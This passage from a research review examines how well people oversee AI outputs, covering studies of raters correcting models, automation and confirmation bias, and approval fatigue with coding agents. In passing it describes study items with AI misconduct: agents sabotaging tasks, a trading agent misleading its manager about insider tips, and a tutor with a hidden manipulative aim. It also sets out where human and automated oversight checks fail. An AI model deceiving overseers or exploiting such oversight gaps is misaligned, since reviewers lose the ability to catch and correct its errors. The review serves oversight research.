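Shi and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, ran a larger study on tasks closer to AI oversight. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 Prolific raters on 3,957 items. For each item, three raters worked alone, three chose from a model's candidate answers, and three used a task splitter. The most common answer in each group of three counted as the human answer. The models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash.

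The items came from eight datasets. In the largest, raters judged statements about different cultures. In others, they decided whether a household robot should carry out an instruction, whether an AI's message was deceptive, or which of two chatbot replies a user had preferred. The rest contained transcripts of agents that might be sabotaging their task, reasoning puzzles, facts to look up, and questions about when law or medicine calls for treating groups of people differently.

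To measure what people could add, write $A = 1$ when the model answers an item correctly and $A = 0$ when it doesn't, and write $H = 1$ or $H = 0$ for the human answer in the same way. Then

$$\Omega = \Pr(H = 1, A = 0), \qquad R = \Pr(H = 0, A = 1)$$

The *correction opportunity*, Ω, is the share of all items on which the person is right and the model wrong. The *risk*, R, is the share on which using the person's answer would replace a right answer with a wrong one. For Sonnet and people working alone, Ω was 12.7% and R was 15.5%. Together with Sonnet's overall accuracy of 65.3%, these two figures determine the rest of the table:

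| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% (Ω) | 62.5% |
| People wrong | 15.5% (R) | 22.0% | 37.5% |
| Total | 65.3% | 34.7% | 100% |

Now imagine a perfect router, a rule that always picks the right answer if either the person or the model has it. It keeps everything the model got right and adds the cases where only the person was right:

$$\Pr(A = 1) + \Omega = 65.3\% + 12.7\% = 78.0\%$$

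Starting from the person's 62.5% and adding 15.5 points gives the same total, 78.0%. The gain over the better of the two is the smaller of Ω and R, here 12.7 points. People and Sonnet were almost equally accurate but made different mistakes, which overlapped less than Sonnet's and Gemini's did.

A third measure is people's accuracy on the items the model got wrong. Shi and colleagues report 36.7%, which is Ω divided by the share of those items (12.7 out of 34.7). This measure is the most informative of the three for oversight, because these are the cases in which a reviewer can prevent a mistake.

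Shi and colleagues deliberately chose tasks on which models fail, so 12.7% is not an estimate of the share of ordinary AI outputs that a person could correct. They excluded benchmarks where a model scored 70% or more, because a near-perfect model leaves little to correct.

Ω also includes lucky guesses. If a person and a model both answered yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, the person would be right and the model wrong a quarter of the time. A perfect router would score 75% although neither knew anything. Guessing which chatbot reply a user preferred comes close to this. On the test items, raters matched the user's choice 46.1% of the time and Sonnet 53.4%, yet a perfect router would have reached 70.4%. No real method could therefore capture all of the opportunity.

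### What help did to these corrections

Shi and colleagues tested showing raters candidate answers, which they call Top-N assistance. Raters with this help were right 61.7% of the time, compared with 62.5% for raters working alone, so it made little difference to overall accuracy. The next table separates the items the model got right from those it got wrong. The figures for the items it got right are approximate because they are calculated from the other figures.

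| Help given to raters | Compared with | Accuracy overall | Where the model was right | Where the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Sonnet | 62.5% | 76% | 36.7% |
| Candidate answers from Sonnet | Sonnet | 61.7% | 84% | 20.6% |
| None | Gemini | 62.5% | 78% | 36.2% |
| Task splitting by Gemini | Gemini | 64.5% | 89% | 21.8% |

With candidate answers, accuracy rose by 7.3 points on the 65.3% of items that Sonnet got right, which adds 4.8 points to the average. It fell by 16.1 points on the other 34.7%, which subtracts 5.6. These effects nearly cancel out, but the correction opportunity shrank from 12.7% to about 7%, so even a perfect router would reach only about 72% instead of 78%. Task splitting raised average accuracy by two points but removed much of people's ability to correct Gemini. Bridgers described this problem, in which a higher average hides worse performance on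 items the assistant gets wrong.

Raters often missed the right answer even when it was among the candidates they were shown. Shi and colleagues showed the candidates in random order and hid the model's confidence so that raters could not just pick the model's top candidate. When that candidate was wrong but another on the list was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time on the deception questions and 16% on the chatbot replies.

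In one deception item, a trading agent bought shares after repeated insider tips. It told its manager that it had considered the tips but had not acted directly on them. The dataset labels this message not deceptive because it discloses the tips. All three raters who worked alone agreed. All three who saw Sonnet's candidates called the message deceptive, but they were less confident than the first group. They seem to have doubted the suggestion and followed it anyway, which would mean that their metacognition detected a problem without changing their verdict.

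Some of the lost corrections probably mattered little, because a rater who copies the model's wrong answer instead of making a lucky guess loses no real insight. But luck cannot explain the results on household robots. When detailed instructions were unsafe, raters working alone gave the right verdict 89.7% of the time, compared with 81.2% with candidate answers and 84.9% with task splitting.

The comparison has weaknesses. Shi and colleagues ran each condition as a separate study, and their records don't show that they assigned raters at random, so they call the differences observational. Some groups were also small. Only 11 people judged the robot instructions without help, against 21 with candidate answers, so a few unusually careful raters could account for much of the gap. Each kind of help also came from a different model, so nobody can tell whether the method or the model mattered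 more.

Data processing could also distort the results. The software that read the answers initially discarded about a quarter of the unaided raters' responses to the cultural questions because of their formatting, but almost none from raters who used the task splitter. This error produced most of the splitter's apparent advantage on those questions until the researchers fixed it.

The effect of the help varied greatly by subject. Candidate answers lowered accuracy by 26.3 points on questions that required looking up facts, where the assistant had no web search, although the model had used search when answering on its own. On the legal and medical questions, both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points. On the held-out part of that dataset, raters went from 37.9% alone to 69.0% with candidate answers, still below the 84.5% that Sonnet scored by itself.

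I expect any assistant that gives its own answer to carry this risk to some degree, and Shi and colleagues suggest trying evidence without a verdict instead. However, the smaller study in May found no such fall, and people given the same kind of help did slightly better, if anything, on questions that GPT-5-mini got wrong. That study tested help only on questions where the model was unsure, and the model's explanations may have been less convincing on those questions.

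### Why routing recovered so little

Another option is to have people judge without AI assistance and decide afterwards whether to use their answer or the model's. In practice, the router, which makes this choice, has no access to the correct answer, so it usually relies on the model's confidence. It uses the model's answer when the model is confident and the person's answer otherwise.

In the May study, people were right and the model was wrong on 85 of 952 questions (Ω = 8.9%). Sending exactly those questions to people would have raised accuracy from 68.9% to 77.8%. The best rule that Xu and colleagues tried sent only 9 of the 85 to people and reached 69.3%, a gain too small for the study to distinguish from chance. The model's average confidence was 0.65 on those 85 questions, about 0.8 where it was right, and 0.52 where both it and the people were wrong. Low confidence therefore mostly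 picked out questions that both got wrong. Even a confidence cut-off chosen after seeing the results would have reached only 69.5%. On the deception transcripts, the model's confidence carried no information about whether it was right.

Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human group. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the results, the average was 0.3 points below the better of the person and the model. Some combinations did help. Pairing Sonnet with unaided raters raised accuracy on the held-out items from 67.0% to about 68%, but a router that always chose correctly between them would have reached 79.1%.

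One way to score a confidence measure is to pick a right answer and a wrong answer at random and check how often the right one has the higher confidence. A useless measure scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. Sonnet's stated confidence scored 0.73 and Gemini's 0.68, while agreement among the human raters scored 0.64. These measures carry some information, but using them to decide which questions go to people can also introduce errors. One rule for Sonnet sent 83 more questions to people than a simple comparison of confidence did, which corrected 17 of the model's errors and introduced 16 new ones.

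Routers, which choose between a model's answer and a person's, do even worse when the model is confidently wrong. The researchers asked each model every question five times and treated agreement between its answers as confidence. On unsafe robot instructions, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times in 39 cases that people had judged correctly, so the router kept Sonnet's answer. Across the robot, deception and sabotage tasks, which resemble safety oversight, two different routers both missed about 59% of the available human corrections. On the other five datasets, both missed only 3% or 4%.

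### What people caught that the models missed

People's advantage over the models was clearest on the robot instructions. Where the objects and actions were spelled out, people refused 48 unsafe instructions that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused only 2 that people accepted. Most adults learn what is dangerous in a kitchen without studying it. However, people were also more cautious in general. They refused 15 safe instructions that Sonnet accepted, and accepted only 1 that it refused. Part of their advantage may therefore come from refusing more readily, which a developer could imitate by making the model stricter. This explanation fits the Gemini results less well, because people caught more unsafe instructions than Gemini did (20 against 8) without refusing noticeably more safe ones.

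On the insider-trading reports, people correctly cleared 31 honest messages that Sonnet flagged as deceptive, and wrongly flagged only 2 that Sonnet cleared. But they missed 4 deceptive messages that Sonnet caught, and caught none that Sonnet missed. Here too, it is unclear whether people understood the messages better or were just slower to accuse.

On the cultural questions, the format explains much of the human advantage. Raters marked each of four statements true or false, and in 93% of items exactly one was true. When Sonnet marked several statements true, people were right in 96 of the disagreements and Sonnet in 23, but when Sonnet marked exactly one, people were right in 20 and Sonnet in 133. A person who assumed that each question had one right answer would do well when Sonnet marked several, even without knowing anything about the culture.

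Xu and colleagues found a more suggestive pattern in conversations where an AI tutor had a hidden aim. People caught attempts at social manipulation, such as steering the user towards a researcher's email address, while the model detected technical threats, such as suspicious links. This division was almost complete, but it rests on just 7 conversations that only people judged correctly and 6 that only the model did. In transcripts of agents at work, people noticed conduct that resembled everyday fraud, while the model flagged wrong amounts buried in routine operations. Some of the answer keys for those transcripts are doubtful because they record whether the sabotage succeeded, so an agent that tried and failed may count as innocent.

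People also did well on facts that took a single search to find, such as the oldest film that Catherine Deneuve produced. On these questions, people contributed a willingness to look something up, which is useful but easy to replace with a better search tool. The model did better when a question required several facts in sequence.

If these patterns reflected stable human strengths, they should help predict where people would beat a model on new tasks. Shi and colleagues tested this by turning the May findings into written instructions that GPT-5.4-mini used to assign each question to a person or the AI. On average this did no better than always using the AI, scoring 4.6 points higher on the deception questions but 6.9 points lower on the cultural ones. Knowledge of ordinary life, including danger at home and the ways people manipulate each other, remains the best candidate for a capacity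 these models lacked, but the evidence is too uneven to support a general list of such capacities.

The results on chatbot replies also weaken the claim that people are by definition more accurate about human values, since having preferences is evidently not enough to predict someone else's. Raters were worse than Sonnet at predicting which of two replies another person had preferred, although neither could see the earlier conversation, which might have explained the choice. When raters and Sonnet disagreed about nearly identical replies, the raters were right 42 times and Sonnet 25 times. When they disagreed about the other pairs, the raters were right 28 times and Sonnet 75 times.

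These findings don't settle whether expertise is redundant. The raters in both 2026 studies were crowd workers, and Xu and colleagues note that specialists might do much better on questions such as graduate-level science. Neither study gave the same assistant to people with and without a particular skill, which the test for a necessary capacity requires. McAleese and colleagues saw reviewers miss bugs because they didn't know a Python library, but an AI critic might supply that knowledge.

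The choice of model also matters, because a stronger model leaves less for people to correct. GPT-5-mini, Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash were all weaker than the best models available by October 2026. In a test that Shi and colleagues discarded as too easy, a model scored 95.8% at finding hidden backdoors in code, so reviewers could have corrected at most 4.2% of its answers.

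## What kinds of assistance help reviewers notice the assistant's mistakes?

In the study by Shi and colleagues, raters who saw a model's candidate answers corrected far fewer of its mistakes than raters who worked alone. Whether other kinds of help can avoid this problem depends on how reviewers come to accept wrong suggestions.

### How a wrong suggestion gets accepted

Suppose an AI critic wrongly tells the online shop's developer that it is safe to retry refunds because the bank ignores repeated requests. She reads the comment before forming her own view, so it becomes the starting point for her thinking about the change. Psychologists call this anchoring. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) cites earlier work in which people made better decisions when they saw an AI's recommendation only after deciding on their own.

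Reviewers can then mistake the critic's explanation for evidence that the critic is right. Buçinca and colleagues argue that people rarely examine each explanation, because doing so takes effort. Instead, they form a general impression of the AI's competence, which the mere presence of explanations can improve. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* mentions a 2021 study in which explanations could make people more likely to accept an answer whether or not it was correct. However, *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises five studies with 731 participants in which explanations did reduce over-reliance, but only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out.

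Next, the developer looks for problems but stops too early. She searches the bank's documentation for ten minutes, finds nothing that contradicts the critic, and counts this in the critic's favour. A participant in an experiment in *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) reasoned the same way about an AI's wrong answer, reporting "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI".

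The developer is now more confident than when she started, although she has learned nothing about how the bank treats repeated requests. She may also be less willing to admit that she doesn't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports this effect even when the advice was wrong and people had a financial reason to be accurate. The questions were about fine visual details in films, which language models reliably make up, so the AI was almost always wrong. Nobody has tested whether the effect is as strong when the AI is usually right. If it is, that matters for oversight, because a reviewer who won't say "I don't know" won't pass the case to someone who could check it.

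Recchia and colleagues distinguish automation bias, which is trusting a machine's output too much, from confirmation bias, which is the more general tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes, wherever the belief came from. The developer shows automation bias if she accepts a comment because a critic produced it, when she would have questioned the same comment from a trainee. Confirmation bias needs no machine, and she would show it by deciding on her own that the change is safe and then skimming past the paragraph that shows otherwise. The two biases can combine when she uses an assistant, because she may believe a claim because the machine made it and then read the evidence in the claim's favour.

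Hiding the assistant's verdict from a reviewer prevents automation bias towards that verdict, but it doesn't counter her bias towards a belief she formed herself. For that, she needs something that makes her look for contrary evidence.

### Evidence without a verdict

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested how much of an assistant's output a reviewer should see in *Human-AI Complementarity*. Raters judged the factual accuracy of 1,918 sentences from replies that Google's chatbot gave real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Trained fact-checkers supplied the reference answers. The raters came from Prolific and were not selected for fact-checking skill.

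The assistant was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the team had trained to check facts in steps. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, explained what they implied for each claim, and gave a verdict. The team ran it 50 times on each sentence, took the most common verdict, and used the share of valid runs that agreed with it as the assistant's confidence. On its own, the assistant was right on 87.7% of the sentences, compared with 75.1% for the average rater.

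Jain and colleagues kept the assistant's verdict wherever its confidence was above 0.62 and gave people the remaining 280 sentences. On those, the assistant was right 60.5% of the time, while the majority verdict of unaided raters was right 71.3% of the time. The combination reached 89.3% accuracy on the whole set. Routing sentences this way helped more here than in the 2026 studies because the assistant's confidence predicted its accuracy well and the sentences that were hard for the assistant were easier for people. The team chose the cut-off using the same sentences, which may slightly overstate the accuracy.

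They then asked what would help people on the 280 hard sentences, where the assistant was worse than the raters it was meant to help. They split raters into ten groups of about 72 people. One group worked without the assistant. The others saw different parts of its output, from search results only to everything it produced, and one saw two full outputs that argued for opposite verdicts. The table gives the accuracy of individual raters in three of the groups. The 45% figure is calculated from the others in its row.

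| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | Assistant right | Assistant wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the assistant | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

Showing raters the assistant's reasoning and verdict raised their accuracy most when the assistant was right and lowered it most when the assistant was wrong. Quotations alone raised accuracy by eight points when the assistant was right and did not lower it when the assistant was wrong. Search results without selected quotations hardly changed accuracy (68.7%), which suggests that the benefit came from the selection. Raters who saw a verdict and a confidence score also over-relied on the verdict. Those who saw only the verdict were somewhat less accurate than unaided raters when it was wrong, but that difference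 could be due to chance.

The tutorial told raters that the assistant made mistakes, and the display said its output could be misleading. The EU's AI Act calls for overseers to remain aware of automation bias, but this kind of awareness did not protect these raters from it. In a further test, raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their verdicts right. On the sentences that the assistant got wrong, this incentive raised the accuracy of unaided raters from about 61% to 67%, but raters who saw the assistant's reasoning and verdicts still over-relied on them.

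One example shows why quotations may be safer than reasoning. The assistant was checking a sentence about strawberries as a source of vitamin C. It reasoned that adults need 40 mg a day and that 100 g of strawberries contain 58.8 mg, and it rated the sentence "accurate" with 95% confidence. But another of its quotations gave the content of fresh strawberries as 5 to 50 mg per 100 g. At 5 mg, 100 g would supply only an eighth of the daily need. The verdict may well be right, but a rater who read only the reasoning would not learn that the sources gave conflicting figures.

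Software also checked that each quotation appeared word for word on a web page, but nothing comparable checked the reasoning. An assistant can draw the wrong conclusion from an accurate quotation. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that they sorted the sentences by whether the final verdict was right, not by whether the evidence was. Their results therefore don't show how raters cope with bad evidence. An assistant could mislead people by accurately quoting only one side.

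The evidence for quotations is also weaker than it looks in the table. Their advantage over no help was the only significant gain in nine comparisons (p = 0.023), so it may be partly due to chance. Raters who saw only quotations also did not do significantly better overall than those who also saw reasoning and verdicts. The evidence that reasoning and verdicts did harm when the assistant was wrong is much stronger (p < 0.001).

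When the team later reopened the task to everyone in the pool, it reached 91.3% accuracy, the highest in the study, by combining the assistant's confident verdicts with the majority view of raters who saw quotations. However, the team compared this with unaided ratings from the first round, and many raters had practised since then. In the last round, unaided raters scored 74.1% on the hard sentences, up from 67.3%, and quotations no longer made a measurable difference. Showing raters the assistant's full output with its confidence score lowered accuracy to 70.0%.

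Practised raters without quotations thus did about as well as unpractised raters with them. Perhaps practice had taught people to find the kind of evidence that the assistant used to find for them. If so, reviewers with this tool have little need for skill at searching, at least on sentences like these. They still need to weigh the evidence, as every rater who saw quotations without a verdict had to do.

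### When research makes people more confident in a wrong answer

Recchia and colleagues chose questions that are harder to check online than a sentence about strawberries. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery, and Lojban, an invented language. Each had two possible answers, and participants knew that the AI was usually but not always right.

In the first experiment, 192 people from Prolific each answered four questions after chatting with GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. Before the chat, half of them also read two arguments written by the model, one for each answer. People were right about 55% of the time before the chat. Afterwards, those who had read the arguments were right 73% of the time and the others 69%, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants would have scored 75% by copying the answers the model gave when asked directly. The extended version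 of *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) gives the details.

People who had read arguments for both sides were more accurate on the questions where the model's direct answer was wrong, and in general they moved less far towards the model's answer. This fits older research in which considering the opposite view reduced confirmation bias. But the researchers had not planned this analysis, and the model was wrong on only one question in four. Readers of both arguments also gave slightly less accurate probabilities overall, which is understandable because people who trust a model that is right three times out of four will usually be confident and correct.

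Recchia and colleagues examined transcripts of 72 conversations in which a person reached the right answer even though the model's direct answer had been wrong. In 40 of them, the person had drawn contradictions out of the model, pieced together the answer from several replies, or both. In another 20, the model had switched to the right answer during the chat and the person only had to accept it. Most of the rest involved luck or a slip. Questioning the model evidently helps people catch some mistakes, but they can't find a contradiction if the model's wrong answers are consistent with each other.

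In the second experiment, participants had far more time and could use the web. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers in Britain to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, the freelancers estimated how likely each option was to be correct, read the answer and explanation from OpenAI's GPT-4, and estimated again. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave a final estimate. Half of them also received six research questions that GPT-4 wrote to help them check its answer. For one item, participants had to choose the better Lojban translation of a sentence about crying at a funeral, and the first research question was about the exact meanings of the two verbs that distinguished the options.

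People with the research questions were right 73% of the time and people without them 74%, which is again not a reliable difference. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, so after roughly 16 hours of research per person, both groups did about as well as if they had copied its answers. The research questions were often poor. Experts judged that only 39% of the questions for the 12 problems GPT-4 got wrong were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

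Research also made people more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones, although less so when the answer was wrong. A person who searches and finds no objection does have some reason to be more confident. Suppose an answer has a 75% chance of being right, and 20 minutes of research exposes a wrong answer 30% of the time and never seems to refute a right one. Then someone who finds nothing should move to about 81%:

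$$\frac{0.75}{0.75 + 0.25 \times 0.7} \approx 0.81$$

But someone who finds the refutation should have zero confidence in the wrong answer. Average confidence in wrong answers should therefore fall, in this case to 0.7 × 81%, or about 57%, whereas in the experiment it rose.

Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise to confirmation bias, and the participants' own accounts support this explanation. But questions that mislead GPT-4 may also lead people to web pages that mislead them too. Separating these explanations would require comparing the freelancers with people who researched the same questions without seeing an answer. The only such group in the extended version had ten members, whom the researchers recruited separately. The group averaged 73%, about the same as everyone else, but two members scored 89.6% and 87.5%, better than all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers. Two others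 scored 50.0% and 58.3%. The group is too small to show whether seeing the answers lowered the scores of people who are good at research.

### What people already knew

These results conflict with an influential earlier success. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) used a design called sandwiching, in which researchers pick a task where a model is more capable than ordinary participants but less capable than experts. The participants try to get reliable answers from the model without expert help, and the researchers then use experts or an answer key to judge how well they did.

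Bowman and colleagues tested people on two tasks. One used exam questions on specialised subjects. The other gave people five minutes to answer a question about a story of some 5,000 words, which was too little time to read it. On both tasks, people who chatted with an AI assistant from Anthropic scored about ten percentage points higher than the assistant alone, and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided. The study had only five participants per task, with 100 questions each. The researchers also excluded one participant from each task who had outscored the model without help, because the design requires people who lack knowledge that the model has.

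Participants reported strategies such as cross-examining the model, and Bowman and colleagues thought these had contributed to the result. But when Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts, they found that on the exam questions, participants sent more messages before giving a wrong answer (5.6 on average) than before giving a right one (4.5), and did best on the questions where they sent none. A replication with a stronger model showed the same pattern. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants answered from their own knowledge when they had it and otherwise accepted the model's answer.

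A reviewer can beat the model without spotting a mistake in its reasoning, by answering the questions she is sure of and copying the model's answers to the rest. Suppose she knows for certain the answers to 40 questions out of 100, and the model gets 65% right on any set of questions. She answers her 40 and copies the model on the other 60, which gives 40 + 39 = 79 right answers, 14 more than the model alone. If a better model gets 95% right, the same strategy gives 40 + 57 = 97, a gain of only two. The gain comes entirely from questions that she gets right and the model gets wrong, so it disappears as the model improves on those questions.

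However, people probably talk longer about questions they find difficult, and that alone could explain why long conversations ended in wrong answers. The reanalysis also doesn't explain the gain in the story task, where participants had no prior knowledge to draw on and conversation length made no difference.

Separating two uses of domain knowledge helps show which human capacities are necessary. A reviewer can use it to supply an answer that the model lacks, which will matter less as models improve. She can also use it to understand and weigh the evidence for an answer that somebody else supplies. Recchia's freelancers often seem to have lacked the knowledge to understand and weigh the evidence. One wrote that research had not brought them close to the answer to a legal question, and that they had "no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

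That makes domain knowledge a strong candidate for a necessary capacity on difficult material, but nobody has yet shown that it is necessary. Recchia and colleagues tested whether professional experience in medicine or law, or having learned an invented language, predicted better answers. They found no effect, but their test was very unlikely to detect one. Of the 116 people in the study, including the group without AI, 16 had medical experience, 10 had legal experience and 3 had learned an invented language. The analysis also treated a doctor as experienced on every question, including those about contract law. Expertise may also have a drawback. Communications of the ACM mentions research led by Susanne Gaube in which highly experienced users could distrust AI outputs too much.

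### Judging first and slowing down

Another approach keeps the advice the same but changes when the reviewer sees it. The idea comes from medicine and aviation, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026). For example, doctors may have to go through a checklist, take a "diagnostic time-out", or name an alternative before they accept a diagnosis. Researchers call these steps cognitive forcing functions because they interrupt quick, intuitive thinking at the moment of decision.

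Buçinca and colleagues tested ways of presenting AI advice in an experiment with 199 people from the crowdworking site Mechanical Turk. Participants saw a photograph of a meal and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI, whose suggestions were sometimes wrong, advised five of the six groups. Two groups saw its suggestion and explanation at once, one of them with a note when the AI was unsure. Of the other three groups, one had to click a button to see the advice, one had to make a choice before seeing it, and one had to wait 30 seconds while the screen showed a message that the AI was processing the image.

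The obstacles reduced over-reliance compared with showing the explanation at once, but people still followed wrong suggestions in cases where they would have done better alone. The designs that reduced over-reliance most were also the ones people liked and trusted least. On average, the obstacles most helped people with a high *need for cognition*, psychologists' term for the motivation to engage in effortful thinking.

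*AI Watchdog* cites a later study with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations about whether psychiatric patients would become violent. The designs failed most clearly among people with a low need for cognition.

The freelancers in the experiment by Recchia and colleagues also had to commit to a probability before they saw GPT-4's answer, and they still grew more confident when that answer was wrong. Committing first clearly wasn't enough to prevent this, but since everyone did it, we can't tell from the experiment whether it helped a little. A first judgement gives a reviewer something to compare the advice with, but the comparison is almost useless if she is barely better than chance on the subject. A reviewer who does know the subject may defend the answer she has committed to even when the assistant is right, which would replace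 automation bias with confirmation bias.

Obstacles also slow reviewers down. A 30-second wait on each of 200 code changes adds 100 minutes to a morning's work. Assistance without obstacles can also take time. In the fact-checking experiment, every form of assistance made raters slower than working alone. Raters took longest when they saw only search results, presumably because they read them. Some of the added time is therefore spent checking, and an assistant that speeds up review may do so by discouraging people from checking.

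Whether people will tolerate the delay depends on the job. Giuseppe Riva, a psychologist in Milan interviewed by Communications of the ACM, expects that professionals in fields such as healthcare and law may accept it, but that consumers and people making routine decisions will usually abandon systems that demand effort. Most code review is closer to routine decision-making. Interrupting selectively is one way to try people's patience less. The article describes a system from the Harvard group behind the meal experiment that asks users probing questions to estimate how much they will rely on the AI, and intervenes more when the estimate is high.

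### What each design asks of the reviewer

Suppose that, instead of a verdict on the refund code, the shop's developer gets a passage from the bank's documentation, according to which the bank ignores a repeated request if it has the same reference number as the original. She now has to realise that the verdict depends on whether the new code reuses the number, and then read the code to find out. The same accurate quotation wouldn't help a colleague who couldn't read code. A reviewer who gets only evidence also has to consider what the assistant might have left out.

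A reviewer who is given arguments for both sides doesn't have to think up the opposing case, but she must be able to compare two fluent arguments. Both may contain mistakes, so a flaw in one doesn't prove the other right. If she questions the assistant herself, she needs to know what to ask and to remember its earlier replies well enough to notice when a later one conflicts with them. If she is given a list of research questions and most of them lead nowhere, she has to recognise the useful ones, which takes some of the subject knowledge the list was supposed to replace.

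Designs that ask the reviewer for a judgement first require her to judge reasonably well without help, and to change her mind when the assistant has the better argument. A compulsory wait requires only patience, but it doesn't help unless she spends the time thinking about the change. A verdict with a full explanation is the easiest kind of help to use, but to use it safely she must notice unaided when a plausible explanation is wrong. In the fact-checking experiment, neither warnings nor extra pay enabled people to do that reliably.

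## What does long use of AI assistance do to reviewers' attention and skill?

Most of the experiments described so far gave people an assistant for a single session, and the longest lasted several weeks. A developer who reviews an agent's work every day for years may become less attentive because almost everything she checks turns out to be fine, and she may become worse at judging code because she hardly writes any. If she is only tired, she can recover over a weekend, but rest won't help her catch the double refund if she no longer understands the program.

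### Approving almost everything

Coding agents often ask the user for permission before they run a command. Users can answer so many of these requests that they stop looking closely at them, which Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi call *approval fatigue* in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026). In Anthropic's coding agent, users approve 97% of these requests, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

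The 97% approval rate doesn't prove fatigue, because if 97 of every 100 commands are safe, a perfectly attentive user would also approve 97. Anthropic contrasts it with the 39% of plans that users reject when the agent submits them before starting work. But people may reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach. Measuring attention requires commands that are known to be bad.

Anthropic ran such a test with 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked on coding tasks in an environment set up for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in a session, but only about 5% did when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

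Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so this decline comes from comparing different people, and those who got through 50 requests may have been quick to approve from the start. The testers also had less to lose than developers working on their own systems. Anthropic had an interest in the result, since it was about to replace most permission requests with an automatic check that approves or blocks each command. Real users might well do better than 13.6%, but they would need to do far better to be a dependable safeguard.

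The automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic's figures are enough to work out how far the testers' refusals overlapped with it:

| | Check blocked the command | Check let it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The correction opportunity, the share of cases in which the person is right and the AI wrong, was 0.6% (6 of 1,053). Combining the testers' refusals with the check would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers caught about 5% of the commands that the check missed, which is where a human reviewer would have been useful. The comparison doesn't include safe commands, so it can't show how often the testers or the check would have blocked harmless ones.

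Experienced users approve fewer commands one by one. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent stops or the user stops it. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. The Decoder, a news site, considered the increase small, writing that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

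Some of the increase probably comes from the change of settings. Users who have turned off approvals can no longer stop the agent by refusing a command, so they have to interrupt it. Anthropic's model Claude classified the reasons for interrupting. In 32% of cases the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Usage records don't show how many harmful actions experienced users failed to interrupt, which is also needed to judge whether they are attentive.

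The records show that people supervise individual steps less often as tasks get harder. Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, people were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic notes that approving every step is less practical when a task has many steps.

### Too much to check and too little to find

Reviewers miss things when they are exhausted as well as when they are bored. *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,488 US workers at large companies, conducted for Boston Consulting Group. It defines "brain fry" as mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools beyond one's cognitive capacity. According to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026), 14% of the AI users in the survey said they had experienced it. ITPro,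 a technology news site, gives figures of 18% for software engineering and development and 26% for marketing.

Workers whose use of AI required a lot of oversight, such as reading and interpreting text a model had written, reported 14% more mental effort (Fortune, 2026), along with 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload. This doesn't establish that overseeing AI caused the fatigue, since people in demanding jobs may both supervise more AI and be more tired. Bedard and colleagues connect the strain with more errors at work, but a survey can't measure how many wrong outputs a tired reviewer misses.

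In *Who wants to be the human in the loop?*, the behavioural scientist Michael Hallsworth distinguishes this overload from what he calls vigilance atrophy, the passivity that sets in when a person has too little to do. A radiologist who signs off scans that an AI system has already read is likely to develop it. The remedies are almost opposite. An overloaded reviewer needs fewer systems to supervise and some hours away from reviewing, while an idle one needs more to do, perhaps by doing some of the AI's tasks.

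Hallsworth notes that both can affect the same person on the same day. The shop's developer might read 200 code changes in a morning and find nothing wrong with 198 of them, which is tiring work. Making her read each change more slowly would tire her more. Letting an AI system filter out the easy ones would leave her with less to read but fewer occasions to use her judgement.

### Why the operator gets the hardest cases

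Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) describes how automation takes over routine cases and leaves the operator responsible for the difficult and unusual ones it can't handle. The operator then loses the practice she got from routine cases. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise the argument, the more the system can do, the more the operator's skill and situational awareness decline, so she is least prepared when she has to step in.

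Hallsworth gives the example of Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009. The autopilot failed at high altitude, and the pilots had to fly by hand under great pressure, using skills they had not practiced for years. They stalled the plane and misread their instruments.

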